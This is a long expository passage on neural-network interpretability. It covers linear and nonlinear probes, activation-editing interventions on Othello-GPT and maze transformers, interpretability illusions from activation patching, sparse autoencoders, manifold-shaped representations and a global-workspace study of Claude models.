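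Comparing linear and nonlinear probes helps narrow down why a probe fails. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, and either the network encodes it nonlinearly or the probe is assembling the answer from simpler parts. It then makes sense to look for those parts, as Nanda did.

Probe results also depend on the layer. Othello-GPT's board becomes clearer towards the later layers, while hand rank and equity in the poker network fade after the early ones, so probing only the last layer would understate what the poker network represents. In language models, the position in the text can also matter. Gurnee and Tegmark dated news headlines more accurately when they probed the activations at a full stop added after the headline than at its last word.

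Results also depend on the examples. The same method that recovered a world map from the largest Llama 2 model reached an R² of only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. The low score is evidence that the model had learned little about those places, but it doesn't show whether the model represents geography in general. Putting ten random tokens before each name also made the probes noticeably worse. With too few examples, a probe can miss a variable that a network represents, as can happen with brains, because a linear probe for the whole Othello board has nearly 100,000 weights to fit. A useful control is to test whether the same procedure, with the same amount of data, can recover something the network certainly represents, such as the square just played.

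A probe's failure is most informative when several kinds of probe have searched every layer for several versions of the variable, with enough data to pass such a check. Even then, it does not prove that the information is missing. An untrained Othello network probably retains much of the transcript, which determines the board, because its random layers add to the input vectors without erasing them. Yet nonlinear probes got only 74.6% of the squares right, because the board was not available in the simple form that the definition of a world model requires.

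## Interventions: changing the internal state and watching the output

A probe can read a variable perfectly from neurons that have no effect on the network's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network with this property. It turns an input x into three activations, and those into an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

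Probes on h₁ and h₃ both recover x exactly. But h₁ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it has no effect on the output. If x is 1 and we set h₃ to 5, the output becomes 5. To tell the two neurons apart, we have to intervene, which means changing them and watching the output. The experiments that stimulated place cells in mice and those that fixed the value of the sentiment neuron were also interventions.

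In larger networks, a variable often lies along a direction that spans many neurons, so researchers edit the whole activation vector h. To replace an old value of the variable with a new one, they compute

h′ = h + αv_new − βv_old.

Here v_new and v_old are the directions for the two values, which researchers often take from the weights of a linear probe, and α and β set the size of the change. Suppose the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and h has a component of 3 along v_old and none along v_new. Setting α = β = 3 then swaps the two components and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The network finishes its computation from h′.

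### Flipping one Othello square

Suppose black is about to move, C6 is black, D4, D5 and D6 are white, and D3, D7 and E6 are empty. Black can play E6, because the new piece would trap D6 against C6. Black cannot play D3, because the line of white pieces below it ends at D7, which is empty. We then edit the network's representation of D6 from "yours" to "mine". On the edited board, a piece at E6 would no longer trap D6, but a piece at D3 would trap D4 and D5 against D6. If no other line allows a capture from either square, E6 is now illegal and D3 is legal. A network that uses its board representation should therefore move probability from E6 to D3. The transcript has not changed, so a network that computes legal moves from it without using that representation should still predict E6.

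Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind to Othello-GPT. Their nonlinear probe gave no single direction for each colour, so they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They edited the activation vector at the latest move, in five successive layers from the middle of the network to the end. In half of their 2,000 test cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach.

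To score an edit, they compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. The error count was the number of illegal moves on the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Both lists have the same length, so every wrong move counts twice. In the D6 example, a network that ignored the edit would have an error count of 2.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single vector addition in each layer, using the directions of their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per position.

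| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a piece, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a piece, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a piece (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a piece (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a piece after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a capture made on the latest move (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

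An average of 0.10 errors means one wrong move in about 20 positions. The network's predictions therefore depend on the board that the probes read. This holds even late in the game, when the network may also have simpler ways of finding legal moves. The edits don't rely on a dedicated neuron for any square, since each edit can shift all 512 coordinates of the residual stream by the amounts in the probe's weights.

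Li and colleagues also edited each network's internal representation of the board one square at a time to see which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was predicting the moves of players who think about the whole board.

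### Edits to more than one square

These experiments changed one square at a time. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million games and tried more ambitious edits. Placing a piece on an empty square worked nearly perfectly in some examples, even though every occupied square in training was either a starting square or named in the transcript.

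Other edits had side effects. When Baldwin flipped the corner square A1 from white to black, the probe's reading of the neighbouring square B2 flipped too, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to B4. The directions for A1 and B2 were not at right angles, so moving the activations along one also moved them along the other. It is unclear whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe picked up a correlation between them in its training data.

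Because of this spillover, changing ten or more squares one by one is impractical. Baldwin instead ran the probe backwards, using the pseudo-inverse of its weights to compute a vector that the probe would decode as the desired board. He then replaced the entire residual stream at the latest move with this vector, which could easily have destroyed all the other information the network needs. Yet in about 28,000 tests, the network's predictions fit the new board best when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. After earlier replacements, the representation mostly reverted to the true game. After later ones, the vector lacked intermediate results that the network needs to find legal moves.

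Baldwin also trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the move closest to it 80% of the time. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but edits along its directions mostly failed. At best, they changed the network's first choice without removing its old preference. They also distorted the board representation, which recovered in later layers. Much of the probe's success may have come from information about the board, because the same kind of probe scored 93% on a network that had never seen biased players. A very accurate probe can therefore give a direction that is of little use for editing.

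### The same moves on different boards

Chawla and colleagues made the test harder by training each network on two games. In one variant of Othello, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost pieces of a trapped line. If black traps three white pieces, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The same transcript can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. In another variant, DelFlank, trapped pieces disappear, and players can move to any empty square next to one of their own pieces.

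The researchers trained a separate probe for each game on the same network, then edited positions from one game using directions from the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the game's own directions, even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The network evidently uses a largely shared board representation for both games.

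A separate signal indicates which game's rules apply. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the researchers traced it to the layer 4 MLP, the layer 5 MLP and one attention head in layer 5. They edited these components on transcripts that fit both games, and measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Ordinary Othello's share was 0.48 without an edit. It rose to 0.68 when they pushed the signal towards ordinary Othello and fell to 0.01 when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. Editing a different attention head in layer 5 left the share unchanged, so the effect was specific to these components.

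In another experiment, one network learned ordinary Othello in two vocabularies, the second of which scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two vocabularies looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. But a single rotation of the residual stream, at any layer except the last, turned activations from one vocabulary into ones that produced nearly perfect predictions in the other. The network had learned the same board structure twice, in different orientations, so a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would not have matched them.

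### Mazes and game simulators

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on written descriptions of mazes. Each description lists the openings between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons, followed by a start and a target, and the network writes out the path. The two networks they studied, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To represent positions in the text, Stan learned a vector for each one, while Terry used rotary encoding.

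To find what to edit, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Terry had one feature for each opening, while Stan had one for each opening plus a general feature shared by all openings. Spies and colleagues suggest this is why earlier edits based on linear probes failed on networks like Stan, since editing along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the general feature.

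The researchers then turned features on or off at every semicolon, in 200 examples per opening, and checked whether the model's path fit the altered maze. Adding an opening worked more reliably than removing one. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals in none. The failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's representation, because they required mazes with one more opening than Stan had seen in training, and Stan could not solve those mazes even without the intervention. However, Stan could sometimes handle an extra opening when the researchers added it to the activations instead of the text.

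*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks built as world models in the reinforcement-learning sense. Both simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong by predicting what will appear on the screen. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts further tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames from each game. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. For the ball in Pong, R² was at least 0.95 for both networks. The probes also recovered the paddle's position and the score in Breakout almost perfectly, but probes on the raw pixels did too, so those results do not show that the networks had computed anything.

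Zhang reports interventions only for layer 5 of IRIS on Breakout. Pushing the activations further along a probe's direction changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97. A push of the same strength had about 16 times as much effect along the paddle direction as along the ball directions.

Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations, but the test is much weaker than the one for Othello. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but did not check whether the ball or paddle appeared in the new place. Larger pushes along an arbitrary direction could also cause larger changes, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The results show that the network's output is sensitive to these directions, but not that they work as the coordinates of a ball or a paddle.

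### Representations that go unused

Language models can build a map from the text they are given and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid or the points of a line. They gave a model either a long random walk through the grid, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, or a list of neighbouring pairs from the line. As the text grew longer, the activations for neighbouring words generally moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the hidden layout. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, all with public weights.

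The models reliably chose a valid next word when they continued the sequence directly, but they did much worse when the sequence was in a user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The map was at least as clear in the second case, so its quality could not explain the drop.

In a second task, the models saw the sequence and then up to ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40%. Accuracy was much higher when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, above 75% for some models, so the models could often learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the learned maps largely "inert", though 40% on the two-step rule is well above the 6% expected from guessing randomly among the 16 words.

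They also tested leading reasoning models of 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were stated, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes.

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples improve accuracy. Each example contained a random walk, some pairs that followed the rule, and a solved problem, with the words arranged differently from those in the final question. Lepori and colleagues had seen little benefit from up to three solved problems, but theirs kept the same arrangement throughout. With up to 32 examples from different arrangements, accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models in the main experiment, on all five layouts.

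Probes recovered the map of which words were neighbours equally well with and without worked examples in the prompt. To test whether the examples made the models use the map more, Matsutani and colleagues erased the few dimensions that carried it and compared the damage with that from erasing the same number of random dimensions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater when the prompt included examples. The examples also changed which directions carried the map, so probes trained on activations produced with examples failed on those produced without them.

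The researchers say the model still uses the map only partially, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating candidate answers. Even so, the same model can have an equally clear map under two prompts and use it more under one than the other. An intervention therefore tests whether a network uses a representation for a particular task and prompt, and a negative result may not apply to other tasks or prompts.

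### When an edit changes nothing

An edit or removal can also fail because the network compensates for it. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which removing one component of a language model activated backup components further along, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose, for example, that component A outputs 3, component B outputs ReLU(3 − A), and the network adds the two. Normally B outputs 0 and the total is 3. If we remove A, B's output rises to 3 and the total stays the same. Someone who removed only A would conclude that it does nothing, although it normally produces the whole output. Removing both brings the total to 0.

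Similarly, in one example from Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues flipped the colour of C4 in a single layer, and the next layer restored the original. The new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably, and they suggest self-repair as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that later layers still have access to information written before the edit, including the unedited vectors at earlier moves. The size of an edit matters too, since Baldwin got some edits to work in a single layer after adjusting it.

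Whether an intervention works can depend on the layer. Chawla and colleagues tested a network trained on ordinary Othello and DelFlank, using long transcripts that fit both games but almost never occur in DelFlank. Pushing the network towards DelFlank's rules had a strong effect in layers 2 and 3 but essentially none in layer 5, so testing only layer 5 would have missed it. This network seems to settle on one game early, whereas the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip does so in the middle layers.

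A broad measure of performance can also hide the effect. When the same researchers removed the components that distinguish ordinary Othello from NoMidFlip, the probability the model gave to valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

Because of these problems, researchers need to edit several layers, vary the strength of the edits, and measure the specific predictions that should change. Matsutani and colleagues also trained a new probe after each erasure, erased whatever it detected, and repeated the process 20 times, so that the network could not easily rebuild the map from leftover information.

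### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can also succeed by using a pathway that is normally inactive. In the three-neuron network from the start of this section, h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0. The direction halfway between them is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Activation patching, a common kind of edit, takes the component along a direction from the run on one input and inserts it into the run on another.

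Suppose we patch the component along v from x = 5 into x = 1. The activations for x = 1 are (1, 0, 1). The components along v are 5/√2 for x = 5 and 1/√2 for x = 1, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), and the activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Normally h₃ alone carries x to the output, but the patch makes v appear to do so, because it turns variation in h₁ into activation of h₂.

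Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. The researchers searched both this MLP and the residual stream for directions that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the output. In the table, 0% means no effect on the model's preference for the correct name, and values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

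| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the entire layer did not change the output in the expected way, which is suspicious. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part, even though patching that part alone does nothing. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

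In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-neuron network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can make v the direction that carries the signal, and that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in this network. They reply that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This defence is reasonable when there is independent evidence about which components produce the behaviour, as there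 was for the names task.

The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this kind of illusion. Their directions came from probes trained to predict the board state, whereas the search in GPT-2 selected directions for their effect on the output. The edits also act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely, and they must produce a whole set of legal moves rather than change one answer.

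To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers map each variable of the algorithm to some part of the activations, change that part, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. But Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that an arbitrarily complicated mapping can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. Like an unrestricted probe, such a mapping can supply structure that the network lacks, so passing the test is informative only if the mapping is simple. For this reason, the vector additions of Nanda and colleagues are stronger evidence than the step-by-step adjustments of Li and colleagues, even though the two methods had almost the same error rate.

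## Feature dictionaries and geometry: finding representations nobody named in advance

A probe can only find a variable that a researcher has thought of. For Othello, researchers could list the 64 squares, but they still began by looking for black and white when the network used "mine" and "yours". Nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, ran into this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, breaks lines of text. Their early probes made little progress, and they later realised they had been looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They got further by starting from a feature dictionary, a large set of directions that an algorithm learns from the model's activations without labels.

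### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common way to learn a feature dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Spies and colleagues used to find the openings in mazes. The method assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a list that may have many more entries than the vector has dimensions, as in superposition. Training has to find both the list and the features that are active on each input.

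Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, set out the standard version. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here b_d and b_e are constants, and each row of W_e works like a small linear probe. ReLU turns negative results into zeros, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. This list of strengths is the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

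x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce the average value of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where m is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

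A small example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the neurons' activations are about (−1, 1.73). An encoder whose rows are these three directions computes −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns this into the code (0, 2, 0), which is correct. But the three directions sum to zero, so the code (1, 3, 1) also reconstructs the activations with zero error. The penalty is 2λ for the correct code and 5λ for the other, so training favours the correct one.

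The penalty also pushes the strengths below the values that would reconstruct the activations best. And it is the same for one feature with strength 2 as for two features with strength 1 each, although the first code is sparser. Karvonen and colleagues therefore raised each strength to a power p, which they lowered from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty is about 1.15 for the single feature and 2 for the pair.

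After training, someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Nobody had to choose these topics in advance, but people can still mislabel the features.

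### Recovering a board from learned features

A dictionary for a language model is hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features it should contain. In a board game, researchers can check the features against the known state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues did this with the original Othello-GPT and a network of the same design trained on 16 million human chess games. For each game, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on the residual stream after layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 features in each dictionary. They compared the features with 128 facts about an Othello board (whether each square holds a black piece, and whether it holds a white one) and 768 facts about a chessboard (whether each square holds each of the 12 types of piece).

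Their first score, coverage, measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact, they found the feature that detected it best, as measured by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of the feature's detections that are right and recall R is the share of true cases that it detects. Coverage is the average of these F1 scores. Their second score, reconstruction, allows features to work together. Using 1,000 games, they listed the features that were right about a fact at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the fact was true whenever any feature on its list was active, and calculated the F1 score for the resulting board.

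| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries recovered most of the board, even though their training used no information about it, but they mostly lacked a single matching feature for each fact. Suppose a feature responds only to one common arrangement of pieces that includes a knight on f3. Whenever it is active, there is a knight on f3, but if it is active in only 30% of the positions with a knight there, its F1 score is 0.46. Together, several such features can cover nearly all of those positions. Someone who looked for one feature per square could therefore conclude that much of the board was missing, as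 could someone who looked for one neuron per square.

Some features were more abstract, such as one that detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others reflected surface properties of the input, such as the presence of a certain token. The scores also depend on the facts the researchers chose to list, so they would miss a feature the network uses but people have no name for.

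### Circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a direction along which activations can be stronger or weaker, which suits some variables poorly. Karkada and colleagues showed that the months of the year form a circle in language models, and no single direction can place every month next to both of its neighbours. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists other examples, including days of the week, which also form a circle, and colours, which lie on a surface organised by hue, saturation and lightness. Shapes like these are called manifolds, and the torus in the activity of grid cells is another.

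Gurnee and colleagues traced a manifold in detail. A model that predicts text with a fixed maximum line width has to predict the line breaks, which requires the number of characters in the current line. But its input consists of tokens of varying length, with no direct information about layout. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well by the third line.

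A linear probe could read the character count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, even though the count does not lie along a straight line in activation space. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

The curve bends through six dimensions, which keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable. If the 150 counts were instead evenly spaced along one direction, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and limiting that length would put neighbouring counts too close together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

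Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range of character counts. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so a count of 50 activates both. A single feature gives only a rough range, but the two or three active at any moment together give a close estimate. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which also divide up a continuous variable.

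Interventions showed that the model uses this representation. Erasing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". When the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, the model's choice between the word and a line break changed to match the substituted count.

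### Beliefs and positions

Sometimes a network's input does not determine the state of the world, so the network can at best represent how likely each possible state is. Suppose a hidden process is in state A, B or C. At each step it outputs the letter of its state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. It then stays in its state with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer who starts by considering the three states equally likely and sees "a" should believe that the process was in A with probability 0.8. After allowing for the possible move, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. If the next letter is "b", the probabilities after another possible move are 0.311, 0.535 and 0.154.

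The three probabilities always add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, with a corner for certainty about each state. Different sequences of letters lead to different points, and together the points form a figure that researchers can calculate from the rules of the process. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden processes of this kind and found the predicted figures in the residual stream. For one process with three states, the figure was a fractal. A linear map was enough to turn the activations into beliefs. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that the linear map worked even for beliefs that imply the same probabilities for the next letter and differ only in their predictions for later letters.

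The same paper examines random walks on a square grid. Each walk has 20 steps and must end at a set place. A small transformer sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. Only the walker's position and the number of steps taken matter for the rest of the walk. For example, if the walker must return to the start and is two squares to the right of it with 12 steps left, the exact probabilities for the next move are about 34% for left, 17% for right and 24% each for up and down.

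The researchers trained networks on three variants: one with a single endpoint, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles. After t steps, with the walker at position (x, y), the activations just after the first attention module depended mainly on three quantities:

x/t, y/t and log t.

The researchers also predicted the activations from the three quantities, the reverse of what a probe normally does, and the quantities explained between 86% and 99% of the variation. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the activations contain little else. Attention produces x/t and y/t by averaging the moves so far, which discards their order. The arrangement of the activations was nearly the same in all three variants, and the MLP after attention turned this map into the predictions each variant required.

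In the variant with obstacles, three positions allow only moves up or down, with equal probability. The network represented them as different places, although the difference doesn't affect the next move.

Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted just as well. Probes could also recover the position from them, but it was mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. Two networks can therefore track position equally well even if only one has an obvious map. The lack of such a map is weak evidence that a network is not tracking position.

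### Steering along a curve

The shape of a representation matters for interventions because a straight line between two points on a curve usually leaves the curve. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway between January and April is about 0.71 from the centre, and the point halfway between January and July is the centre itself, which is equally far from every month. An edit that moves the activations along such a line can put them in a region the network never uses.

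Goodfire demonstrated this with a network that simulates a car in a valley. The network predicts the next image from the current one and an instruction to accelerate left or right. Its activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving the activations along this curve made the car in the predicted images move smoothly up and down the hill. When the researchers instead moved them in a straight line between two points on the curve, the images became garbled, or the car jumped to a different position where the line crossed the curve again.

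A 2026 paper by Wurgaft and colleagues extends the idea to larger language and multimodal models and links the geometry of their activations to the geometry of their outputs. This suggests another reason an edit along a probe's direction can fail. The model may represent and use the variable, but the edit may move the activations off the manifold.

### One curve cut into many features

A dictionary can also hide a manifold by splitting it into pieces. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder represented this curve with 23 features. The features' automatically generated labels included words beginning with "Port", the word "Corporate" in titles, "Horde" in gaming contexts, and names for parties in legal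 opinions.

None of these labels refers to rhyme. Each describes a small stretch of the curve, so someone reading the list would have little reason to group the features together. The ten features for character counts were easier to recognise as a family because each covered a range of the same number. Even there, Gurnee and colleagues describe a "complexity tax", because the dictionary breaks one curve into many parts and interactions that the researcher must reassemble.

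This is a particular problem when looking for world models, because a map consists of relations between places. A dictionary might contain features for many small regions of a map but no feature for the whole map. To find the map, researchers have to examine how the features' directions are arranged and which features are active together. Researchers similarly found the torus in grid cells from the joint activity of many cells.

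### A workspace without a separate part

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a division of labour inside Claude models that does not correspond to any part built for it. The paper draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's plain-language companion, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), contrasts breathing and posture, which the brain adjusts automatically, with a mental image that a person can describe. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

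The researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream would affect the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The method also gives each token a direction in every layer. At any one position, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

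These few directions have a large effect on reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

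Other tasks hardly depended on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An experiment on line length had a similar result. When the model had to state a line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, no numbers appeared, and the same swap did not change where it broke the line.

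The lens therefore missed a count the model was using. Researchers using only the lens to study the model as it wrapped text might have concluded that the model does not track line length, although other work had found the count represented along a curve.

Removing the most active lens directions from a range of layers also had uneven effects. Accuracy on multi-step questions fell to near zero under the strongest version, while scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. The workspace is thus a set of directions in the shared residual stream, used mainly for some kinds of task. It does have some dedicated machinery, because a small group of attention heads seems to specialise in copying these directions between positions. Disabling the top 1% of heads by this measure cut the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations from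 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see several close similarities to the human workspace. But the lens can only identify concepts that have a single-token name, and it lists words without showing how they fit together. A readout containing "knight", "bishop" and "f3" would not show which piece was on f3, so the lens alone cannot establish that a model represents a layout. The researchers also don't know what causes information to enter the workspace, or whether the early layers lack such content or hold it in a form the lens cannot read. They report no evidence that the processing outside the workspace is divided into separate modules.

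### Criticisms of feature dictionaries

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This seriously weakens any argument that a network has learned a concept because its dictionary contains a feature with a sensible label. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature for the word "Corporate" may show only that the input contained that word.

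The board-game results include a control that addresses this objection. The same kind of autoencoder recovered almost none of the board from networks with random weights, with reconstruction scores of 0.08 for Othello and 0.01 for chess, so the dictionaries of the trained networks must reflect something those networks had learned. The control works because it takes real computation to determine where the pieces are from a list of moves. Claims about features in language models need a similar control, or an intervention, before they count as evidence of a world model.

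A second criticism is that dictionaries have been disappointing in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than probes built on autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Linear probes also did better than the dictionaries on both board games. This is partly because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, so it is usually the better choice when researchers know what they are looking for. Dictionaries are more useful for discovering what to look for. In the line-breaking study, the researchers used them to find the right variables after probes had failed.

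### Are the neurons already clean?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata makes a more fundamental criticism, that dictionaries solve a problem networks don't have. He writes that researchers wrongly took neurons with several apparent meanings as evidence of superposition, and that the network's own neurons are the right units to study.

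Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata had helped find a circuit in it that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata then re-examined the circuit and found that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also found that a neuron known for responding to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a changed architecture and the same size and training data.

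Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many responses that seem unrelated turn out to be extensions of an original one. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as one job.

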